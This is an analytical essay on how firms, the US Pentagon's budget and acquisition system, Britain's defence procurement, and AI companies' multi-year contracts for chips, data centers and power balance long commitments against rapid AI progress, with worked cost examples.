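Central banks have better data, because they choose firms to represent the economy and have no planning method to sell. They ask mainly about spending, so their results are a guide to commitments. For *Results of the second-quarter 2025 survey* (2025), Bank of Canada staff interviewed senior managers at about 100 firms in May 2025. Roughly half had difficulty forecasting even near-term conditions for their business, and about a quarter had reduced their plans for investment or hiring. Many firms continued investments already in progress but held off on new ones, as when home builders delayed new projects. Managers told the Bank they were reluctant to make costly decisions that would be hard to reverse if conditions changed, which is close to Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning about irreversible investments.

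US companies behaved in the same way. The Richmond Fed (2025) reported that more than four in ten finance executives surveyed by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks had postponed, shrunk or cancelled investments over trade concerns in the first half of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, uncertainty was still among executives' main worries, but the Richmond Fed (2026) found that investment plans had changed little since the third quarter of 2025. About a third of firms planned to invest in buildings and almost two-thirds in equipment.

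Both results concern tariffs, which give firms a better reason to wait than AI does. A government may settle a trade dispute within months, giving a firm that waited the information it needs, but a firm that waits for AI to stop improving could wait indefinitely. Technology executives have not been waiting. Those in Gartner's survey expected their AI investments to grow by more than 35 percent in a year, even though their budgets were tight.

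Organizations have kept their long-term outlooks more than their long-term commitments. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes three to ten years as the standard window for strategic discussion in large companies, with only 1.2 percent planning beyond ten. Kristie Grinnell, the chief information officer of the technology distributor TD Synnex, told CIO Dive that her company still needs a vision for several years ahead so that the business knows where technology is heading. She said the company has changed how it builds flexibility into its plans. It defines success by results rather than by particular tools, so it can replace a tool without rewriting the plan. Shell, Texaco and Elf had separated outlooks from commitments in much the same way.

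The spread of usage-based pricing is the clearest sign that AI itself shortens commitments, but it is poor evidence of what customers wanted because suppliers chose that pricing. A survey would give better evidence if it asked the same firms how many years their plans cover, how long their AI contracts bind them, and how both compare with the plans and contracts for their other spending.

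## Fixed multi-year plans: the Pentagon's budget and acquisition system

Public rules set how far ahead the US military plans. The Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, writes a five-year spending plan. It asks Congress for the first year's money and can spend that money only on what Congress approves. This process is called planning, programming, budgeting and execution (PPBE).

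Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, set up the original version of the Pentagon's budget system in 1961. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had written their budgets much more independently. McNamara had used a similar method at Ford, and he wanted to judge programs by what they added to a common purpose. Bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles all serve to deter a nuclear attack, so he compared them with each other, whichever part of the department owned them. *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (McGarry, 2022) lists a financial plan covering several years among the system's six founding ideas. Such a plan suits a submarine, whose first year of funding is a small part of its total cost to the Navy.

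### One piece of software, from need to money

Suppose that in October 2026 an Army brigade finds it needs software to sort the video its drones bring back, and an AI company already sells a similar product. The brigade wants $20 million: $12 million to adapt the product, $5 million for computers and $3 million for the first year's support. Fiscal year 2027 has just begun, and the Army sent its proposals for 2028 to headquarters in the summer, so the software would normally go into the budget for fiscal year 2029.

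| When | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Planning guidance sets priorities for the 2029 budget | The under secretary for policy, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Until summer 2027 | The Army fits the software into its five-year program and cuts something else to make room | The Army's leaders |
| Summer and autumn 2027 | Headquarters reviews the Army's program | The director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation leads; the deputy secretary signs the decisions |
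| Autumn 2027 | Headquarters checks prices, and whether the Army can spend the first year's money in time | The comptroller |
| December 2027 | The defense budget goes to the White House | The Office of Management and Budget |
| February 2028 | The president sends the budget to Congress | The president |
| February to September 2028 | Committees hold hearings, amend the request and pass the spending bills | Congress |
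| October 1, 2028 | Fiscal year 2029 begins | |

These are the usual dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) and in the final report of the Commission on PPBE Reform (2024), a 14-member panel Congress created to examine the system. If every step is on time, the Army can start looking for a contractor 24 months after the brigade's request. The commission found that an issue often takes two years to get through every stage, and sometimes four or more. At AI's current pace, the product the brigade saw in 2026 will be largely obsolete by then.

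Pentagon officials told the commission that they can change a budget very late if senior leaders care enough and all parties agree. The deputy secretary could fund the software sooner by adding it to the 2028 budget during the autumn 2026 review, and the money would arrive 12 months later, in October 2027. This route works for only a few important things each year, and one brigade's video software is unlikely to be one of them.

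### A five-year plan that officials rewrite every year

Officials recompile the Pentagon's five-year plan, the Future Years Defense Program, every year, and only its first year becomes a request to Congress. On paper it is close to a rolling plan, but it behaves like a fixed one because decisions take effect two years later, which is twice the interval between reviews.

In June 2022, according to McGarry, Pentagon officials were spending the 2022 budget, following the 2023 budget through Congress, writing the 2024 budget and planning for 2025. An official who learned that month that a technology had changed could respond freely only in the 2024 budget and the plans for 2025.

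The Pentagon's planning horizon is not unusual. The commission's comparison of defense budgets lists five years or longer for China, four to seven for France, and rolling five-year purchasing plans for Singapore. Australia plans ten years ahead, with firm funding for the current year, high-confidence estimates for the next three, and provisional figures for the rest. It also plans about 20 percent more purchases than it can afford, so that when one project runs late another can use the money, and it reviews the list twice a year. Australia therefore plans far ahead but makes firm commitments only for the near term, much like the arrangement Grant found at Shell, Texaco and Elf.

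### Money with a purpose and an expiry date

The brigade's $20 million would arrive in several parts, because Congress appropriates defense money in separate funds, which officials call colors of money. Research money pays for developing something, procurement money for buying it in quantity, and operations money for running it. Operations money generally expires after one year, research money after two and procurement money after three. Because agencies then have five more years to make final payments, the Pentagon is handling money from at least ten budget years at any time.

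Separate appropriations for development, procurement and maintenance suit a tank, which engineers design, a factory builds and a unit then drives for thirty years. Software rarely has such distinct stages. If a contractor retrains a brigade's model to recognize a new type of drone, the work could count as development or maintenance, and the program manager has to decide which before paying for it. Federal law restricts each appropriation to its stated purpose, so the wrong choice can be illegal.

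In 2025 a program office could shift up to $15 million from other budget lines into a line without asking Congress. For research and procurement, the limit was the lesser of $15 million or 20 percent of the line, so a $20 million line could grow by only $4 million. Larger shifts, and shifts of any size that start a new program, need approval from all of the congressional defense committees, which can take many months. The brigade's software has no budget line yet, so even a small shift to fund it would need that approval.

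Congress is often late as well. When it has not passed the spending bills by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which extends funding at about the previous year's level and generally prohibits new programs. According to the commission, the Pentagon typically goes about a quarter of the year, or longer, without knowing its final budget. Congress did not pass the 2026 defense appropriation until early February 2026, four months into the fiscal year. With a similar delay for 2029, the brigade would wait 28 months before anyone could sign a contract.

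Late budgets also distort spending on ongoing work. Operations money mostly expires on September 30, and Congress requires the department to commit 80 percent of it by the end of July. An office that learns its budget in February has under six months to do most of a year's buying. The commission heard that offices then pay for lower-priority work to avoid losing the money.

### The 2024 commission, and what became of its advice

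The commission worked for two years and interviewed more than 400 people before it reported in March 2024. Its main criticism was that PPBE cannot respond quickly to new threats or new technology. Interviewees said that technology is hard to predict even three to six months ahead, let alone the two to four years the budget requires. The commission also found that planning guidance often came after the services had started writing their programs, too late to shape them.

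Most of this evidence is testimony, and many of the witnesses were officials and contractors who would gain from looser rules. Some interviewees instead blamed the planning stage, saying it sometimes produces programs too expensive for any likely budget, which then have to be changed repeatedly. If they are right, a faster calendar would produce unaffordable plans sooner. The commission did not settle the question, and it also credited PPBE with strengths, such as making leaders consider costs in later years.

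The summary of the Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* lists 28 recommendations, beginning with replacing PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. The services would send headquarters one submission instead of separate program and budget documents. Congress would see the budget arranged by military capability, with research, procurement and operations money for the same weapon side by side. These changes would simplify the process but barely shorten it, because the new guidance would still come out in February of the year before the budget goes to Congress. For the fiscal 2029 budget, that is February 2027, 20 months before the money becomes available.

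The commission's recommendations about the year in which the Pentagon spends the money would do more to speed up the process. The commission wanted to let the Pentagon keep 5 percent of operating funds for a second year, start some new programs under stopgap budgets, and pay for software without assigning every task to a funding category. It also wanted to raise the limits on moving money.

Adoption has been partial. The last recommendation, for a team to oversee the others, became law in the 2025 defense act. In January 2025, the Department of Defense's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* set out 26 initiatives meant to reach their goals by 2028. The first recommendation has made no visible progress. In June 2026, the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* web page was still about modernizing PPBE, and its "evolution timeline" was marked as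 coming soon.

Changing the rules on how the money can be used requires Congress. The Department of Defense's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025) lists the Pentagon's requests from July 2025. The Pentagon wanted 5 percent of operations money to last two years, which for the Army alone meant $2.9 billion out of $59 billion. It also wanted to raise the $15 million limit to $25 million for research, $30 million for operations, $40 million for procurement and $100 million for science and technology accounts, and to drop the 20 percent rule. These requests are close to what the commission recommended, but the committees that would have to grant them would lose control by doing so. In *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget*, McDougall (2026) reported in August that lawmakers supported the administration's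 spending ambitions in some areas and resisted its plans for how the Pentagon would spend the money.

### Ways around the calendar

Since about 2020 the Pentagon and Congress have also tried to speed up particular kinds of purchase. The software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon set up in 2020, frees software programs from many of the steps designed for weapons. A program must show that its software works well enough for real use within a year of first committing money to it, and deliver new capability at least once a year after that. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for software. The pathway would help the brigade a great deal from October 2028 onwards, but not in the two years before, because it doesn't change when the Army gets the money.

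The single-fund pilot addressed the "colors of money", the separate budget categories for different kinds of spending. Starting with the 2021 budget, Congress let eight programs pay for developing, buying and maintaining software from one research account. A program manager in the pilot could retrain a model without first deciding whether the work counted as development or maintenance. Congress was slow to extend the idea, and in July 2025 the Pentagon was still requesting flexible software funding.

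Drones raise the same problem more sharply, because a model that works at the front in spring may be useless by autumn, once the enemy learns to jam it. In its 2026 request, the Army sought broader budget lines for drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare, so that it could switch products without going back to Congress each time. The Pentagon asked for matching permission to move money under an Army "agile funding" pilot. Of all the reforms, broader lines best preserve the value of being able to switch, because the Army still commits a sum two years ahead but can choose the drone in the month it buys.

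The broadest reform is the acquisition overhaul of November 7, 2025. Hegseth replaced the officials in charge of groups of programs with "portfolio acquisition executives", who have more authority to make trade-offs among cost, speed and performance across related programs. He also ordered changes to how the services agree on what a weapon must do. The 2026 defense act, enacted in December 2025, wrote the executives' role into law. It is an authorization act, so it sets policy but does not provide money. A portfolio executive who wants to move $50 million from a failing program to a promising one still faces the limits on moving money.

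Nobody knows yet whether the overhaul works, and earlier reforms give reason for caution. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that the reforms will not last without sustained support and structural change. A program that starts under one secretary of defense will usually deliver under a later one.

### Thirty days for a new AI model

AI models have the shortest deadline. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, Hegseth wrote that the military could not work with models "that are months or years old". He ordered the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. If the task time horizon of the best public model doubles every 3.6 months, a 30-day delay makes it about 1.2 times that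 of the model the military is using.

The target is timed from the day a company releases a model, so it does not depend on the budget year, but meeting it requires having money available at any time. The strategy draws on the large 2025 tax and spending law, which Congress passed outside the regular defense budget, and on a "Joint Acceleration Reserve" of money that headquarters withholds from other uses. Holding some money back is a sensible answer to a slow budget, but it leaves less for other programs, and Congress knows less precisely what it is paying for.

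The early results are mixed. On 16 June 2026, Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* that the military would get ChatGPT on its internal AI site in early July. It arrived on 31 August, about eight weeks late. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described months of security testing before the release. The approval covered only unclassified work, although the strategy had promised leading models at every classification level. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's Grok arrived the same day, joining Google's Gemini.

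The Pentagon was admitting a new supplier, not updating a model it already used, so this case doesn't quite test the 30-day target. Checking a company's systems for the first time may take months and then make later versions quick to approve. If every new version needs similar testing, the Pentagon can't meet the target. How soon the next models from these three companies appear on the site will show which is true.

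The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced AI models from several suppliers. It also bars companies from materially modifying an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement is reasonable, since a model that changes overnight could fail in the middle of an operation, but the wait for approval may limit how fast the military can adopt new models.

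The same memorandum requires agencies to review their AI guidance every year. The Pentagon's AI strategies have been changing faster than the budget process can keep up with. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that the January document was the Pentagon's third of its kind in as little as four years. Because the budget process takes two years, money that officials request under one strategy may well arrive under the next.

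### Twelve years to a first delivery

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examines the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 programs, reports that the average time for a major program to deliver a first capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO expects this average to rise further because several programs have postponed intermediate steps without moving their final delivery dates.

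The budget process accounts for only part of the 12 years. Getting into the five-year plan takes about two years, and later changes have to wait for further budget cycles, so the full share is larger, though nobody has measured it. Much of the rest is engineering. Nuclear submarines and new bombers are among the hardest programs the military attempts, and they take a long time in any system.

The middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early production, shows the limits of shortening a deadline on its own. Its programs are meant to finish within five years, and the Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that entered this route did so with immature technology, and GAO found programs that reached the end without producing anything fit for use. Of eight current programs it looked at, seven still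 had technology that needed more work. The shorter schedule had not made the research any faster. GAO recommended that programs either start with proven technology or develop the unproven parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

GAO's remedy suits AI fairly well because commercial AI models are already on sale. A program can start with this year's model and replace it later, provided that engineers designed the system to allow it, whereas a missile program that needs a better seeker must wait for one to be invented. Modular design lets a platform that lasts thirty years run software that is replaced within months. The January strategy requires program managers to use open designs with documented connections so that other companies can supply replacement parts.

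GAO has doubts about whether the Pentagon will carry out its 2025 reforms. It wrote that the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim, and that the result was the same slow, step-by-step development. In *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), a June report to a House subcommittee, GAO put the losses since 1990 at billions of dollars and decades of time. Most of the programs behind the 12-year average began well before the new rules of November 2025, so the average will reflect little of their effect for years.

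### What the long plans are good for

The best reason to keep the system is congressional control, which depends on officials saying in advance what they want to buy. The Pentagon publishes thousands of pages of budget justification each year, and the commission found that allied countries did not always offer the same openness. A fund that officials can spend on whatever seems best at the time is harder to check, and much easier to waste or to use for something that Congress would have refused.

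Congressional committees have reason to hesitate to approve flexible funds for the Pentagon, because it cannot fully account for its fixed funds. *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances* (Stone, 2026) reported in November that the department had failed its financial audit for the ninth year running, although an official said that a majority of its units had passed for the first time. The commission also recommended auditable accounts, and the department aims for a clean audit by 2028.

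However, Congress could keep control of the Pentagon's money without every current restriction. The commission compared the Pentagon with other federal agencies. NASA gets most of its money for two years, so stopgap budgets have little effect on it. The agency that maintains nuclear warheads gets most of its operating money with no expiry date and can move it within a program without regard to colors of money, but it cannot use that freedom to start a new program. Congress has kept its authority over both agencies, which suggests that the one-year expiry date on most military operating money is more a habit than a constitutional necessity.

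Suppliers give a different reason for long commitments. A company that makes missiles needs special machine tools, trained staff and parts from dozens of smaller firms, and it will not pay for a new production line based on one year's order. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin announced a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to raise production of the PAC-3 MSE, an air-defense missile, from about 600 a year to 2,000. The Pentagon's AI strategy, released the same week, demanded new AI models within 30 days. Both the short deadline and the long commitment were probably right, because an AI supplier has millions of other customers and will improve its product whether or not the Pentagon buys it, while the missile has very few buyers, nearly all of them governments.

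Long contracts also save money. Under multi-year procurement, Congress lets a service buy up to five years' supply of a weapon in a single contract, so the manufacturer can order materials in bulk and keep its workforce steady. Ronald O'Rourke, a longtime naval analyst at the Congressional Research Service, estimated that this could save a few or several percent compared with yearly contracts.

That is worth having, but it is small next to the cost of buying something obsolete. Suppose a missile costs 100 for each year's supply under yearly contracts, or 95 under a five-year contract, which comes to 475 in all. Before each of the four later purchases there is some chance, q, that the military stops wanting the missile for good. Yearly contracts then cost on average

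100 × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³ + (1 − q)⁴].

This falls below 475 once q is above about 2.6 percent a year. With a saving of 10 percent, the limit is about 5.3 percent. Real contracts let the government cancel for a fee, which raises both limits somewhat. An interceptor or a destroyer can plausibly stay below these limits, but hardly any AI product would, because its chance of being replaced by something better within a year is many times higher. The calculation shows why Congress requires a stable design before it approves one of these contracts.

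### Britain sorts purchases by speed

The US reforms mostly add exceptions to a single calendar. Britain's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, instead set a different deadline for each kind of purchase. The Ministry of Defence is to sign contracts within two years for major platforms such as ships and aircraft, within one year for upgrades to equipment already in service, and within three months for commercial products. The review also called for spending at least 10 percent of the equipment budget on novel technologies each year.

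The three-month limit is a little shorter than the current doubling time for AI, so a buyer who meets it will sign a contract for something close to the best available. Two years is slow for a product that changes monthly but quite fast for a warship, which will still be at sea in the 2050s. Under this scheme the brigade's video software would count as a commercial product, and the army could have a contract by January 2027, before Pentagon planners issue guidance for the 2029 budget.

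That comparison makes Britain look better than it should, because British deadlines end when a contract is signed and assume that the money is available. British budgets do make it easier to get the money in place. According to the commission's survey, the Ministry of Defence plans three to five years ahead and has a ten-year equipment plan that officials update annually. With Treasury approval, the ministry can also move money that Parliament has already approved from one program to another of the same type. An American program manager would need approval from several congressional committees to do the same.

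Britain still has to provide the money to meet the new procurement deadlines. The government promised to publish a Defence Investment Plan in autumn 2025, setting out what the forces would buy and how much they would spend, but it missed that date. A procurement team will struggle to sign a contract within three months if it has to wait longer than that to learn its budget.

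## Long commitments AI companies cannot avoid: chips, data centers and power

The Pentagon wants AI models within 30 days of their release, but the companies that make them buy their own equipment on a timetable closer to the Navy's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, must pay Amazon for computing until April 2036. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, it has also taken a twenty-year lease on a data center campus in Kentucky. Anthropic cannot know what Claude will be able to do in 2036, but Claude will still need chips, a building and electricity.

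### Models in weeks

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after safety tests, Reuters reported in September. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

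Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company wrote quarterly roadmaps without expecting to ship exactly what they listed. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has said he designed it for the model he expected six months later. A leading model does not stay ahead for long. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a developer that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months and then lose its margins. Amodei did not dispute the figure, though he expects the race to build ever bigger models to level off eventually.

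A two-month lead and a ten-year contract can coexist because the contract is for computing, which any model can use. Chips leased for five years may serve dozens of models, and each training run can be as short as the training-run limit requires. Anthropic has also built software that moves work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which took years of investment, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The software lets Anthropic change what it runs on each supplier's machines, but Anthropic still owes each supplier the money.

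### Years for the power line, months for the chips

Chips have the shortest and least stable lead time. During the 2023 shortage, buyers of Nvidia's H100 chip waited eight to eleven months, but by early 2024 analysts at the bank UBS put the wait at three to four months.

Buildings take longer. Amodei told Patel that building or reserving a data center takes "a year or two", and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives two to three years. Using an existing building can be much faster. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, got a cluster of 100,000 chips running in Memphis in 122 days by moving into an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines.

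It used turbines because the grid is the slowest part. The International Energy Agency estimates that a new transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight years to build, and found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest group of data centers, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the largest new data centers might wait up to seven years for a connection. Companies that want to be sure of having power therefore sign long contracts early. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed Three Mile Island reactor for twenty years. The owner expected to restart the reactor in 2028.

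Because these lead times differ, a buyer can decide in stages. Suppose a company wants a new site running in January 2030. The power line takes four years, the building two and the chips nine months. The company must apply for power in January 2026 and start the building in January 2028, but it can choose the chips as late as April 2029. If computing per dollar keeps improving 1.35 times a year, the rate in Epoch AI's training-run estimate, the chips on sale in April 2029 will do about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as those of January 2026. Chips are also the most expensive part of an AI data center, so the company can put off the largest payment longest.

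Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips that partners install in dedicated buildings. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it secures the data center space early and waits to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". It cannot always wait, however, and has also committed to buy capacity on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. The final bill depends partly on how much capacity arrives.

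### What the contracts bind

Anthropic had to publish its commitments when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. It owes three cloud companies minimum payments "regardless of actual usage" (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If it uses less than the minimum, it pays Google and Amazon the difference, with some exceptions. A week after the first filing, an amendment raised the Google minimum from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

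| Supplier | Amount | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Same terms as Google |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Same terms, and it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

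The SpaceX figure looks much like the Amazon one, but Anthropic can end the SpaceX agreements at short notice. SpaceX's charges reach about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both agreements would be over by the end of May 2027. Even at the full rate until then, it would pay at most about $15.5 billion for 2027, an eighth of the headline amount. SpaceX has the same right to leave, so Anthropic could also lose the computers at short notice. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this could happen before the replacement capacity is ready.

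Anthropic's total obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule: $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September, $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's bill is slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $17.0 billion a quarter. Payments through 2030 average about $106 billion a year, roughly one and a half times that pace. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing, but it does not need another tenfold increase.

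About a quarter of the commitments in the previous version of the filing, $213.8 billion of $895.4 billion, could be canceled or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to a company called Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure its own building lease.

Suppliers insist on minimum payments for much the same reason that the missile maker wanted a seven-year order. A company that builds for one customer usually has to borrow, and its lenders want to know who will pay for what it builds. One financing vehicle that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, which helps Google design those chips, guarantees $29 billion of it.

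Anthropic's customers have promised it far less in return. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Usage-based pricing lets AI buyers commit for only a month at a time, while the seller still has to make commitments that last years. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign for several years with a fixed minimum, which would shift some of the risk back to them.

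OpenAI publishes less about its contracts, and its totals are mostly planning figures. In late 2025 it spoke of spending $1.4 trillion over about eight years. By February 2026 it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. Futurism took the cut as a sign that the company might have taken on more than it could handle, though part of the cut came from the shorter period. In July the projection rose to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). A presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), but that figure may include infrastructure that the February one left out.

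Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated in November that OpenAI's disclosed contracts would total $614 billion by 2030 if every project runs on time, with yearly spending peaking in 2031 (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon usually last five to eight years, so a target for 2030 leaves out some of what OpenAI will owe. OpenAI's short-range forecasts have also changed. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts this year's cash loss roughly 80 percent above an earlier projection.

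### Buying a year too early

In February 2026 Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic did not buy far more computing if he expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year in January. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic had to order computing for the end of 2027 almost immediately. If it assumed that growth would continue, it would order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. Amodei said that if revenue then came to only $800 billion, nothing on earth could save the company from bankruptcy, a remark Fortune (2026) also reported.

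The example is extreme because a company that spends all its expected revenue on computing fails if revenue falls short at all. For a more careful buyer, suppose that each dollar of revenue requires 58 cents of computing, as at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The table gives the yearly surplus or loss, before wages and all other costs, for four order sizes and three outcomes. Revenue cannot exceed what the computers can serve.

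| Computing ordered per year | Tenfold growth continues (demand of $1,000 billion) | Growth is fivefold (demand of $250 billion) | Tenfold growth comes a year late (demand of $100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 0 | −$750 billion | −$900 billion |
| $580 billion | +$420 billion | −$330 billion | −$480 billion |
| $300 billion | +$217 billion | −$50 billion | −$200 billion |
| $100 billion | +$72 billion | +$72 billion | 0 |

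Amodei's position is closest to the third row. He spoke of supporting "hundreds of billions, not trillions" of revenue, and asked Patel how much more a company would gain from $1 trillion of computing a year than from $300 billion. Patel replied that it would gain a lot if a competitor had bought the trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. The table omits the risk Patel raised because it counts unserved demand as money lost for only one year, while customers may switch to a competitor and stay there.

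The losses are temporary in both of the bad outcomes. With fivefold growth, demand passes $1 trillion during the following year, and the contract becomes useful. But the company has to pay the bill before then, and nobody would lend it the $750 billion it would need.

The delay that a company can survive also gets shorter as its growth gets faster. If computing costs a fraction f of planned revenue, and revenue multiplies by G each year, the plan can slip by

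12 × ln(1/f) / ln G

months before computing alone uses up all the revenue. With f at 0.58, that is 9.4 months for a company that doubles each year, 4.1 months for one that grows fivefold, and 2.8 months for one that grows tenfold. To survive a full year's delay at tenfold growth, it could spend only a tenth of planned revenue on computing. This is a good reason for Anthropic to plan, as Amodei said in December 2025, around a growth rate near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible.

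Anthropic had bought too little computing. Its third-quarter revenue ran at about $68 billion a year, while tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought it to only about $42 billion by mid-August. Anthropic covered the difference with $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which cost significantly more than the same capacity under its long contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, linked the purchase to the quarter's loss. That overstates it a little, because Anthropic would have made a profit without the $2.0 billion it also booked for matching donations. The operating margin adjusted for such items is a better measure, and it fell from 19 to 15 percent, mainly because of the short-term computing. On quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, that drop comes to roughly $700 million, far less than any of the losses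 in the table.

### When rents fall

Other companies made the opposite mistake and rented more servers than they needed. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes brokers who say that AI startups are quietly looking for someone to take over rented servers. According to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), one of the sellers is a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month. It rented enough servers for its busiest periods and also pays for them between training runs.

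A company that has rented too much computing capacity can resell it, but it usually wants to sell when others do too, which lowers the price. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply in late November. Rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips on multi-year contracts fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). A company that signed just before the fall and sublets at the new price recovers 60 to 70 percent of what it pays for that capacity.

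Some renters saw a smaller fall. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, got three- to five-year leases at 20 percent below the average October rent. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters, but said that large training clusters were still getting more expensive. New US export controls also added to the oversupply by keeping chips on the American market that would otherwise have gone abroad. A few weeks like these are weak evidence of a trend, but they do show that rents can change by more in a month than the usual premium for a short contract.

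### How long a server lasts

Cloud companies disclose a planning horizon in their accounts, the number of years they expect to use a server. They spread the server's cost over this period, called its useful life. For a $60,000 server with a useful life of six years, the yearly cost, called depreciation, is $10,000. With a useful life of three years it is $20,000, so reported profit in each of those years is $10,000 lower, although the company has spent the same money.

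Amazon and Meta have recently changed their estimates of how long servers last in opposite directions. Amazon raised the estimated useful life of its servers from five years to six in 2024, then cut it back to five for some of them from January 2025, citing the faster pace of technology due to AI in its annual report. In the same month, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The two estimates are only half a year apart, and the companies use their servers differently, so either could be right.

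Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, thinks all such estimates are far too long. In November 2025 he argued that AI chips go out of date in two to three years, and that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers were still using chips from 2020 heavily, and that these chips earned more than they cost to operate. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported that when a lease on chips from 2022 ended, it leased them to a new customer at about 95 percent of the old price.

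The reply depends on older chips moving to less demanding work. A chip that is too slow to train a leading model can run a smaller one, or process a company's documents overnight. Even training does not always need the newest chips. In the student study of 95 training runs, developers used chips that had been on sale for an average of two and a half years. But Nvidia and CoreWeave were describing a shortage, when customers take whatever they can get.

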